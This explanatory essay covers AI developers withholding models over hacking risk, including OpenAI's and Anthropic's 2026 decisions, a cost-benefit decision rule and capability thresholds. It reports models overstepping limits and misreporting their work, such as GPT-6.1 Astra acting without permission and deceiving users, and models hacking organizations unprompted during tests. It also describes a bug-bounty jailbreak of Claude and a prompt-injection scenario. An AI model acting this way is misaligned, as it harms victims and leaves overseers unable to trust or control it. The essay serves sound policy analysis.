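# Withholding AI programs that hackers could use to cause serious damage

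## What withholding means and how hackers turn an AI program to damage

In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced that it would not make its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available, citing the model's "large increase in capabilities." Instead, it gave a limited set of partners access for defensive security work.

A model of this kind is a program that a company trains on very large amounts of text and code. It answers questions and writes software, and when it works as an agent, it also carries out tasks on its own by running other programs and visiting websites. Releasing a model means letting people outside the company use it. Some companies offer a hosted service, where the model stays on the company's computers and customers send it requests. Others build the model into a product or put its files online for download. Withholding a model means declining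 to release it, or delaying, narrowing or weakening its release, because of what attackers could do with it.

Developers seldom withheld AI programs before 2026. OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for nine months in 2019, but according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the industry then settled on releasing models with protections. Models' skill at hacking reopened the question of whether to withhold them. Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and a tool that finds flaws for people to repair can also find them for people who want to break in. Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director during the GPT-2 affair and later co-founded Anthropic, wrote that such an AI "can easily be repurposed for offensive purposes".

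### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider make it do something its owner never intended. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anyone able to connect to an OpenBSD machine could have used it to crash the machine. An exploit is the working code, or the sequence of steps, that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Writing an exploit can take much more skill than finding the mistake, and Anthropic saw a clear difference between Mythos Preview and its earlier models in this skill. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old vulnerability in FreeBSD, another operating system, and, according to The Decoder, built a working exploit for it with no human help.

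A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the people who could fix it, so they have had no days to prepare. Once they learn of it, they write a patch, a correction that users then have to install. Many machines still run old versions for months or years, and a published patch shows attackers where the mistake was. People who find a flaw therefore often practice coordinated disclosure, which means telling the software's maker privately and publishing only after a fix or a deadline.

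### Three routes from a hacker to damage

In misuse, the attacker is the program's user and uses it to harm other people. Hackers used Claude, Anthropic's model, against the Mexican government. According to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, they took 150 gigabytes of data from four state agencies, and the theft affected 195 million taxpayer records. Claude refused at first, but the hackers claimed to be working on a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and persisted until Claude complied. Anthropic later banned the accounts.

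The hackers got past the refusal with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Safeguards are the developer's measures against misuse. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and use classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. Developers also check who their customers are and monitor what they do. These measures can work together. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes how the company trained its flagship model, launched in September 2026, to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI also retested the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing.

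Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack "depends on what safeguards its developers put in place, and how they test them" (reported in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). This is roughly right for misuse, but much less so for hijacking and theft.

In hijacking, an attacker takes control of a program that is working for someone else. Suppose a firm connects an AI assistant to its mailbox and customer records. An outsider sends the firm an ordinary-looking message that contains an instruction for the assistant to forward some of those records. If the assistant does so, the outsider has carried out a prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material an AI system reads so that the system acts against its user's interest. The developer can't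 ban the outsider, who has no account with it, and an identity check on the firm would have found nothing wrong. Protection therefore has to be built into the product. Its makers can restrict what the assistant reads and what it may do without a person's consent, and they can train it to ignore instructions in other people's messages. Even an ordinary model with no skill at hacking can do harm this way, because the harm comes from what the firm has connected it to.

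Theft means copying the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An intruder in the developer's network, or an employee with the right permissions, could copy a strong model's weights and run it on other machines with no classifier in front of it and nobody watching. The thief could also train the model to stop refusing requests. Better safeguards on the hosted service would not slow the thief. The remedy is conventional computer and building security. Anthropic is setting up new computing systems to protect its weights, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In October 2026, Anthropic added the physical security of its data centers to its published goals.

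Withholding a program protects against some of these routes better than others. It works most directly against misuse, because attackers cannot log in to a service that does not admit them, though they may find another model that will do. It helps against hijacking only to the extent that fewer copies are running in fewer places. Giving the program to a few trusted firms may do little even there, because a bank with a powerful assistant is just the sort of target a hijacker wants. Withholding does nothing or almost nothing against theft, because a model that no customer has used is still on the developer's servers, and stronger models are more worth stealing. Anthropic acknowledged to Axios that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

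### Forms of withholding, from mild to strict

Releasing a program with abilities removed is the mildest form of withholding. At launch, GPT-6 Astra would review code for security flaws, but OpenAI had blocked it from creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Anthropic does something similar with Claude Fable 5.1, which is open to the public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which is for vetted organizations. The company describes them as the same model with different safeguards, according to mythos.one's unofficial guide, *How to Use Claude Mythos*. Fable declines high-risk security requests or passes them to other Claude models. The "removed" abilities are only blocked. They are still in the weights, and a jailbreak may reach them. But the developer can loosen or tighten the block at any time, so no form of withholding is easier to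 adjust.

In a staged release, a developer gives access to one group of users at a time, so it can stop if it sees trouble in one group before admitting the next. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI opened the model to businesses first so that they could deal with vulnerabilities. Paying ChatGPT customers and outside programmers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), which leaves a security team little time to fix anything.

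Limited access means that the developer releases a model only to users it has selected or verified, without promising access to anyone else. The standard example is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered to the partners in its defensive program, Project Glasswing. AWS announced it to cloud customers under the same restriction in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). A developer can also apply several forms of withholding to one model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, blocked some of its abilities for ordinary users, and limited its most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

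A developer can also delay release until some condition is met. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" a "critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under OpenAI's rules, a critical model can potentially find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The company added safety tests and launched the model four weeks later, after the critical rating had been confirmed. Its condition for release was stronger protections around the ability, not proof that the ability was absent. Anthropic set a similar condition in April: it would try out new safeguards on a less dangerous Claude Opus model before making Mythos-class models broadly available.

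Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026 described three delays, and the press conflated some of them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. This was withholding, and it had no end date. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. That delay limited use inside the company, not release. The six-week delay in the headline was the third. Scripps News explains that Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, which Amodei called a proactive step that no particular risk had prompted. This was not withholding, because the model did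 not exist yet.

Shelving, the strictest form of withholding, means deciding not to release a particular model or version. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had no plan to release an internal "Model 2" that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The developer keeps the weights of a shelved model, so it can still release the model later or build on it.

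A developer can undo any of these choices by releasing more. Whether it can take a release back depends on how it released the model. Either the developer or a government can switch off a hosted model. A timeline by The Next Web describes how Anthropic withheld its most powerful model and later released it, and how the White House then shut it down. But a shutdown can't recover what attackers have already stolen or take away the exploits they built before it.

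An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, and the developer cannot recall them once they are published. Every user then has the same access to the weights as someone who stole them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this as a reason for caution when he delayed an open-weight model in 2025. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", he wrote in a post quoted by The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for its free downloads, adopted a similar view in December 2026. Its new policy, which Reuters' *China's DeepSeek sets limits on open-source models* summarizes, covers models that match or surpass the world's leading systems in any of four risk areas, including cyberattacks. DeepSeek may not release such a model for public download unless its assessment documents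 a margin of safety. It also plans to test models intended for download without the extra filters of its online service, which is sensible because downloaded copies run without them.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, a case on the boundary

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Its stated reason was the model's own conduct, though the headline of Euronews' *OpenAI postpones release of latest AI model over security concerns* (2026) could suggest a concern about hackers. The model had fallen short at "staying within scope and authorization", as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI had reported progress in this area with GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier.

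*OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (Digital Trends) reports that in internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission and turned to outside tools even when that could be unsafe. The model also misreported what it had done, and *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI found more of this deceptive behavior than in the previous model. Part of the difficulty was a trade-off between persistence and respect for limits. The model had become less likely to give up on a task halfway, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described how hard it is to get an agent to push through obstacles and still respect its limits.

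Customers with honest purposes would have run into the same faults without any attacker involved, so the decision not to release the model was not withholding in the strict sense. The outcome for the public was the same, since the model did not come out.

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public while describing it as its best-aligned model "on essentially every dimension we can measure", as quoted by The Decoder. An aligned model behaves as people intend, but better alignment does not remove the danger that a user with bad intentions will misuse it. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to paying subscribers. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the model carried the critical rating for hacking, and that OpenAI had widened its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. Within two months, OpenAI had stopped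 one model because of how it behaved and released another with the highest rating on its own scale for hacking ability.

Still, a developer can withhold a model for both reasons at once, as happened in 2026. A model uses the same skill to break into computers whether a criminal directs it or it resorts to hacking on its own while pursuing another task. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists that year's hacking incidents. OpenAI attributed an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to its own AI, which had used stolen credentials and a zero-day. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organizations, and Google reported that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test. No outside attacker was directing any of these models. In November, Anthropic cited both dangers. According to Johnson,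 it feared that without matching safeguards its model was more likely to be misused or to take unauthorized actions such as hacking.

Hijacking may be a second link. A planted instruction can do more harm in an agent that uses outside tools without being asked than in one that stops to check with its user. This is a modest inference. OpenAI did not list hijacking among its reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, and a model that reliably resists planted instructions might well overstep on its own.

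Where a developer gives mixed reasons, it helps to ask what would have made the release acceptable. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to look for the cause of the model's faults, apply further training that rewards the correct behavior, and reuse the same base model in later versions of GPT-6. Stricter identity checks on customers would not have made that release acceptable. The releases that Anthropic paused in November needed a better misuse classifier.

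## The argument for withholding, premise by premise

When a developer holds back an AI program because of what hackers might do with it, it is relying on five claims:

1. The program would let attackers do serious damage.
2. Some attackers will try to use it.
3. Safeguards will not reliably stop them.
4. Withholding the program keeps the ability from them for long enough to matter.
5. The damage avoided is greater than the benefit lost.

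The argument needs all five premises. A developer whose safeguards work can sell even a very dangerous program, and a developer whose rival will sell the same ability next week gains little by withholding its own. Anthropic relied on all five when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview, though on a modest version of the fourth. According to *The Deferral Trap*, it wanted defenders to get ahead before equivalent abilities reached less responsible actors. So it expected others to catch up, and withheld the program to give defenders time.

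### Objections, and the evidence that would settle them

A model can do well on hacking tests without making attackers much more destructive, because criminals already have tools that work and real victims may notice an attack and respond. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated the yearly damage from nine kinds of attack, with and without the best AI available in autumn 2025. AI raised the estimate for seven kinds but lowered it for top-level espionage and for ransomware against large companies, partly because the estimators expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. Most of these estimators were experts simulated by a language model, and AI has improved a great deal since. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Oracle's Gambit* that the UK's AI Security Institute found Mythos Preview to be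 the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion from start to finish. The best evidence on damage would come from trials in which people attack realistic targets with and without the program, but Murray and colleagues point out that such trials are expensive and, for state espionage, impossible to run realistically.

Hardly anyone doubts that some attackers will try to use the program, but they may be few, or may use it only for routine work. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reviews the abuse reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and concludes that attackers mostly use models to work faster and rarely for new kinds of attack. It also cites the first documented ransomware operation that a language model carried out entirely by itself, in July 2026. Developers' account records and investigations of real break-ins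 could help show how many attackers try, though both undercount because they miss attackers whom nobody caught.

Safeguards can be useful without stopping everyone, because many criminals will do something else if getting past them takes a week of work and risks a ban. Murray and colleagues left safeguards out of their calculation because determined attackers could get around them. That assumption is fair, but it is a poor guide to what casual attackers would do. To find out how well its safeguards work, a developer needs to have skilled people attack them for as long as a real attacker would, and count how many get through.

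The fourth premise fails if attackers have a good substitute. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes the gap between closed and open-weight models on hacking tasks as real but narrowing. As Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, withholding delays only people who have no other way to get the ability, and they may include more defenders than dangerous attackers. The relevant measurement is how long it takes attackers to get a model that performs comparably to the withheld one on the same tasks.

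Withholding a program also keeps it from people who would use it to fix software flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws before the program had any public release, according to Landolt and colleagues, and most software makers had no such access. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders in general need AI that can attack. But it recommends keeping such agents in audited environments and releasing them in tiers according to measured ability, which is closer to limited access than to open release.

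Giving everyone the program might not leave defenders better off, either. An attacker needs only a working exploit, while a defender has to write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Landolt and colleagues show in a mathematical model that the attacker's path stays shorter when both sides have equal tools. Publishing software flaws often favors defense, but *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) warns against assuming the same of AI research. Counting how many flaws defenders fixed and how many attackers exploited after similar releases would help to show which side benefits more. Happe and colleagues use a similar comparison as an ethical test, under which the makers of a hacking tool should withhold it if it lowers the barrier to misuse significantly more than it aids defense.

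### A decision rule

All five premises are matters of degree. A program can be fairly dangerous and its safeguards fairly good, and then a list of yes-or-no claims gives no answer. A developer can put an estimate in place of each claim, and withhold when

N × s × d × r > B

N is the number of attackers who try to misuse the program, and s is the chance that the safeguards fail against any one of them. If an attacker gets past the safeguards, d is the damage they do, and r is the share of that damage they could not have done otherwise. B is the benefit people lose if the developer withholds the program. The left side is the expected extra damage from a release. All the figures have to cover the same period, such as a year.

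Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that 1,000 attackers try in a year, each success costs the victims $50 million, half of this damage would have happened anyway (r = 0.5), and withholding would cost the public $200 million. If the safeguards failed against everyone, the extra damage would be 1,000 × $50 million × 0.5, or $25 billion. The break-even value of s is therefore $200 million divided by $25 billion, or 0.8%. The developer should withhold the program if the safeguards fail against 2% of attackers, which would add $500 million of damage, but release it if they fail against 0.2%, which would add $50 million.

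Mistaking a rate per attempt for s, which is a rate per attacker, can reverse the result. Testers may report the rate per attempt, but attackers can try more than once. If a safeguard fails on 0.2% of attempts and each attacker makes ten independent attempts, it fails against about 2% of attackers. Five attempts per attacker are enough to pass the break-even point.

The damage figure also needs care. It must be an average that includes failed attacks, because an attacker who gets past the safeguards may still fail to break in anywhere. Murray and colleagues instead treat the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success as separate factors. They multiply these by the number of attackers and the attempts each makes in a year, and note that the product could also include a factor for getting past safeguards.

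Attackers also differ. A state agency is more likely than an amateur to beat the safeguards, and probably does more damage afterwards, but it is more likely to have a substitute. An opportunistic attacker with no other route gains nearly everything the program offers, as Commey shows. So it is better to calculate the product for each group and add the results than to multiply averages across all attackers.

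B depends on the form of withholding. The public loses less if the developer gives limited access to a few hundred defenders than if it shelves the program, so the developer should make the comparison separately for each form it is considering. B and d do not capture some harms. In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019), Crootof, a law professor, listed ten factors to weigh before publishing AI research. Several match the rule, including the size and likelihood of the harm and the opportunities lost by not publishing. But Crootof would also ask whether the victims will learn of the injury, can trace it to its source and will get compensation. The rule adds up dollars regardless of whose they are, even though the people hackers rob are often not the people who benefit from the program.

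Nobody knows these quantities well. Murray and colleagues compared human and simulated experts' estimates of the increase in damage from ransomware against smaller companies, and the humans' estimate was in places more than ten times as high. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions. If N and d in the invented example could each be three times too high or too low, the break-even value of s could be between about 0.09% and 7%. The rule gives a clear answer only when the measured failure rate is well outside that range. If the rate is inside the range, the developer at least learns which estimate it most needs to improve.

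### DREAD, an earlier attempt at a rule

Software engineers had tried to reduce this kind of judgment to a number long before. Microsoft's DREAD system, which appeared in a 2003 book, scores a software flaw from 0 to 10 on each of five scales: damage, reliability of the attack (which Microsoft called reproducibility), exploitability, affected users and discoverability. A flaw scores 10 for damage if an attack would destroy the whole information system, and 10 for exploitability if the attacker needs only a web browser. Engineers add up the five scores and deal with the highest totals first, according to *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026). Crootof reports that researchers have since proposed DREAD scores for machine-learning systems.

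DREAD did not work very well even for ordinary flaws. Shostack + Friends Blog's *The DREAD Pirates* says that different people score the same flaw differently, especially in the middle of the scale. A team that fixes everything above 6.5 will fix a 7 and leave a 6, though nobody can say how the two differ. People also tend to underestimate how easily outsiders will discover flaws in their own product, and the discoverability score can go from 1 to 10 in a day if someone publishes the flaw. DREAD also leaves out the cost of a repair, so a flaw in a popular feature can get the top score and stay unfixed. Microsoft repeatedly found that its DREAD scores conflicted with its ranking of flaws reported from outside, and replaced DREAD with another method, the "bug bar."

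Another weakness of DREAD is that it adds the scores. A flaw that scores 10 each for damage, reliability and affected users gets at least 30 points out of 50, even if no attacker could ever find it. Multiplication handles such cases better. If safeguards never fail, s is zero, so the extra damage is also zero, however strong the program is. The decision rule also accounts for substitutes and the downsides of acting, which DREAD omits.

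But the rule's result can also change overnight, because one published jailbreak can raise s for every attacker. A developer therefore has to repeat the calculation after release, which is of little use unless the developer can still act on the result.

### Why an irreversible release needs a stronger case

A developer can act on a new answer if it hosts the program, but not once people have downloaded the weights. While debating conservation, economists worked out the value of being able to change a decision later, in Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty* (1974).

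Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. The owner of a piece of wild land can build on it now, or leave it alone and decide in the next period, when it will be clear how valuable each use is. Building now settles the matter for both periods. An owner who waits can choose the better use in every case. If E stands for the expected value, seen from today, the value of waiting is

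E[max(build, preserve)] − max(E[build], E[preserve])

The value of waiting is never negative, because picking the better option in each case does at least as well, on average, as always picking the option with the better average outcome. This does not depend on risk aversion, so an owner who cares only about the average outcome should still count the value of waiting and weigh it against what building would have earned in the first period.

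The invented example can show how this works for weights. Suppose the developer does not know whether publishing them would cause $50 million or $500 million of extra damage a year, and puts the chance of the higher figure at one in four. Expected damage is then $162.5 million a year, which is less than the benefit of $200 million, and by the decision rule the developer should publish. But suppose it could find out the true figure within a year. These are the expected net gains over two years, on the generous assumption that downloadable weights do no more damage than a hosted service:

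| Choice | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | $37.5 million | $37.5 million | $75 million |
| Wait a year, then publish only if damage would be low | $0 | $112.5 million | $112.5 million |
| Offer a hosted service now, and switch it off if damage is high | $37.5 million | $112.5 million | $150 million |

Waiting is better than publishing, even though publishing passes the rule. Under the rule alone, the developer could publish if the chance of high damage was below one in three. Counting the value of waiting lowers that limit to one in five. The hosted service doesn't need this extra margin, to the extent that switching it off ends the damage.

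Commey handles the same problem differently, by subtracting a one-time penalty from open-weight releases because nobody can recall the copies. A developer could use either method but should avoid counting the same loss twice.

OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. In the example, a year that taught the developer nothing would cost it $37.5 million. Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD chapter cites climate policy, where warming continues while governments gather information. Similarly, withholding an AI program could allow a break-in through a flaw that defenders would have found with the program's help.

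The value of waiting may also be small compared with other considerations. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered considerably less than correctly estimating the ordinary values of the forest and farmland. The original proofs also concern all-or-nothing choices. When the choice is one of degree, such as how many users to admit, the preference for waiting does not always hold, though *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than economists had recognized.

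### Rare disasters and misleading averages

The decision rule uses average damage, which is a poor guide if most attacks do little damage and a very few do an enormous amount. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed, meaning that extreme events make up a large part of the total. Murray and colleagues think damage per attack is probably fat-tailed, though this is their judgment and not a measurement.

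Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 999 of every 1,000 successful attacks cost $5 million each and the remaining one costs $45 billion. The average is $50 million, as in the earlier example. A developer with records of 100 successful attacks would have about a 90% chance of finding no disaster among them. In that case, it would estimate d at $5 million and calculate a break-even value for s of 8%, ten times the correct value of 0.8%. It would then wrongly conclude that safeguards that fail against 2% of attackers are good enough.

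A correct average can also mislead. A failure rate of 2% might mean that about 20 of the 1,000 attackers find their own way past the safeguards every year. It might also mean that there is a 2% chance each year of someone publishing a jailbreak that works for all 1,000. Expected extra damage is $500 million a year in both cases, but in the second case it averages out from 49 years with no extra damage and one year with $25 billion. If three years passed with no sign of extra damage, the developer could almost rule out the first case, since some 20 successful attackers a year would be hard to miss. But it would have learned very little about whether the yearly chance of a jailbreak that works for everyone is 2% or 10%.

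Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a given amount. A developer could set a limit on that chance and withhold a program that fails either the limit or the decision rule. The limit should also apply to the harm from withholding, because benefits can be fat-tailed too. A defender using the program might find the flaw that would have led to the $45 billion disaster.

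### Who has to prove what

With estimates this uncertain, the decision often depends on who has the burden of proof. Inconclusive evidence leads to withholding if the developer must show that the program is safe, and to release if the objector must show that it is dangerous.

Crootof, writing during the GPT-2 affair, saw a reason to lean toward withholding because it can be reversed later, unlike publication, and nobody can foresee every misuse. She also warned that a strong form of the precautionary principle, which treats uncertainty about harm as a reason not to act, could halt useful technology. A literal demand for proof of safety would have this effect, since no number of failed attacks proves that the next one will fail.

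A demand that s be below the break-even point is more reasonable, and in principle a developer can meet it. To be 95% confident that s is below 0.8%, the break-even point in the example, the developer would need about 370 independent testers, each as skilled and persistent as a real attacker, and all of them would have to fail. Far fewer testers could show that s is too high. If two of the first 20 got through, that would be strong evidence, because safeguards at the break-even point would let at least two through only about 1% of the time.

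Outsiders cannot test a program that only the developer has, which is a reason not to leave the burden of proof with the objector, even if the objector has the easier task. The developer also may not be candid. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) observes that the laboratories best placed to learn about a technology's harms often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, and so have little incentive to report truthfully what they believe. It proposes a fixed tax on risky research and a hard limit on experimentation, which a regulator can apply without having to trust what the laboratories report. For an AI release, it seems sensible to make the developer pay for the evidence and to let outsiders with full access to the program collect it.

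When the risk is in doubt, the decision can depend on whether the release is reversible. A small hosted release is a reasonable way to learn more because it can be withdrawn, unlike published weights. Some developers have accepted the burden of proof. OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra over an ability it could not rule out, and DeepSeek made the release of its strongest downloadable models depend on a documented margin of safety.

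A developer that withholds a program should also provide some evidence. Crootof pointed out that a company can exaggerate a danger to keep its research to itself, and some critics accused OpenAI of fearmongering over GPT-2. She argued that developers should disclose what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that others can judge whether the concern is credible. Anthropic did much of this in April 2026, when it published a 244-page account of a model it did not plan to release to the public.

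## How much hacking ability is too much to release

Developers train new models every few months, and estimating the damage each one could do takes a lot of guesswork. Hacking ability is much easier to test, so developers tend to set a level of it in advance, called a capability threshold, test each new model against that level, and tie certain precautions to the result.

### OpenAI's two levels, and other ways to draw the line

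OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains in general terms that a High model could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and a Critical model could open unprecedented ones.

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes a model with High hacking ability as one that can develop "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems", or that gives meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. SC Media's *OpenAI lays out its plan for major advances in AI cybersecurity features* paraphrases this with more emphasis on scale, saying a High model could automate either an entire hacking operation or the discovery and exploitation of significant flaws.

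According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them without human involvement. The second is to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal. A hardened system is one whose owner has set it up to resist attack, for example by removing functions it does not need.

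Both the High and Critical levels include zero-day exploits against well-protected systems, so the main difference is how much a person has to contribute. A High model may still need a skilled operator, while someone who could get past a Critical model's safeguards would need to do little more than state a goal. The step from High to Critical therefore increases both the number of people who could do serious damage and the damage each could do.

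OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* attaches these requirements to the two levels:

| Level | Before release | During development |
|---|---|---|
| High | Safeguards that "sufficiently" minimize the risk of severe harm | No general requirement for safeguards against that risk |
| Critical | The same | Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model |

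Neither level is a ban on release. OpenAI may sell a model at either level once it judges the safeguards good enough.

A developer could also define a threshold by the harm that would follow from releasing a model instead of by what the model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer to this by covering the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". Google DeepMind's 2025 policy likewise set a cyber threshold for models that would help attackers enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Anthropic's 2025 policy had no formal cyber threshold and listed hacking as needing further study.

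A threshold based on harm is closer to what a developer wants to know, but applying it requires estimates of how many attackers there are and what they could do without the model. A threshold based on ability requires only a test, but the test may measure something other than what makes a model harmful.

### The evidence on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview depended more on the model's skill at building exploits than on its skill at finding flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), published on an Anthropic website, calls this skill at building exploits one of the primary motivations for offering the model through Project Glasswing instead of releasing it generally. Mythos Preview could turn a flaw into an "exploit primitive", a limited ability such as reading memory that should be off limits, and then combine several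 of these into a complete attack. Combining them matters because a modern browser or operating system has several layers of protection, and a single flaw seldom gets an intruder through all of them.

To measure hacking ability, Anthropic had the model look for zero-days, which are previously unknown flaws in software. This is a better test than an old exercise because the model cannot have memorized the answers. But once the software's maker fixes a flaw, the next model faces a different problem, so the test is hard to repeat and two models' scores are hard to compare. Outsiders also cannot check most of the findings until the flaws are patched.

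Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, also reports a "striking leap in scores" over earlier models on many standard tests. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published a system card for a model it was not selling.

There were good reasons to doubt Anthropic's claims in April. The company had chosen and run the tests itself, and it benefits greatly from a reputation for building the most powerful model. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that probes its models for dangers, called Mythos Preview "extremely autonomous" and said it had the skills of an advanced security researcher. Such a comparison is hard for outsiders to check. The company also announced that the model had found thousands of serious flaws,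 but this did not establish how many of them an attacker could actually use.

Mozilla's 271 repairs to Firefox are good evidence that the model found real mistakes, because a software maker has little reason to patch a flaw that does not exist. They are weaker evidence that the mistakes were dangerous, since makers also fix flaws that nobody could have turned into a working attack.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested more directly whether Mythos Preview could carry out an attack. It gave the model a simulated company network in which a successful attack takes 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of 10 runs in April 2026, and a newer version did so in 6 of 10 in May. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also reports continued improvement on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks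 into a prepared system to retrieve hidden text. AISI described the improvement on long attacks as significant.

Ten runs is a small sample, so three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The improvement from April to May could also be luck. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would still get at least six of them about 18% of the time.

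Still, an attacker does not need a reliable model. If each run has a 30% chance of success and the runs are independent, five runs give an attacker an 83% chance of at least one success. This assumes that nobody notices the failed runs and shuts the attacker out, and nobody was watching for them in AISI's simulation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the network from the April test as small and weakly defended. AISI had also planted a route through the network for the model to find.

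One can accept AISI's result and still reasonably doubt that Mythos Preview would get far inside a well-run bank. But that doubt is a poor argument for releasing the model to everyone, because many small firms and public offices have weakly defended networks, and criminals can choose their targets.

### GPT-6 Astra, from "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI could foresee its models reaching the High threshold. GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The company then announced that it would plan as though every new model could reach High. It first treated a released model as High in February 2026.

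Only six months later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Without waiting for proof, it tightened security for its stronger models, with isolated testing environments and more protection for their weights, and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

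The threshold therefore affected OpenAI's own staff before it affected any customer. This is sensible, because a model could be stolen or start hacking on its own before launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that by the time of release, new versions had to pass alignment tests before employees could use them, and then went through a period of restricted use inside the company.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence behind the Critical rating of 1 September. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the problems or their solutions in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. The flaws were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra did far better on this test than its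 predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process.

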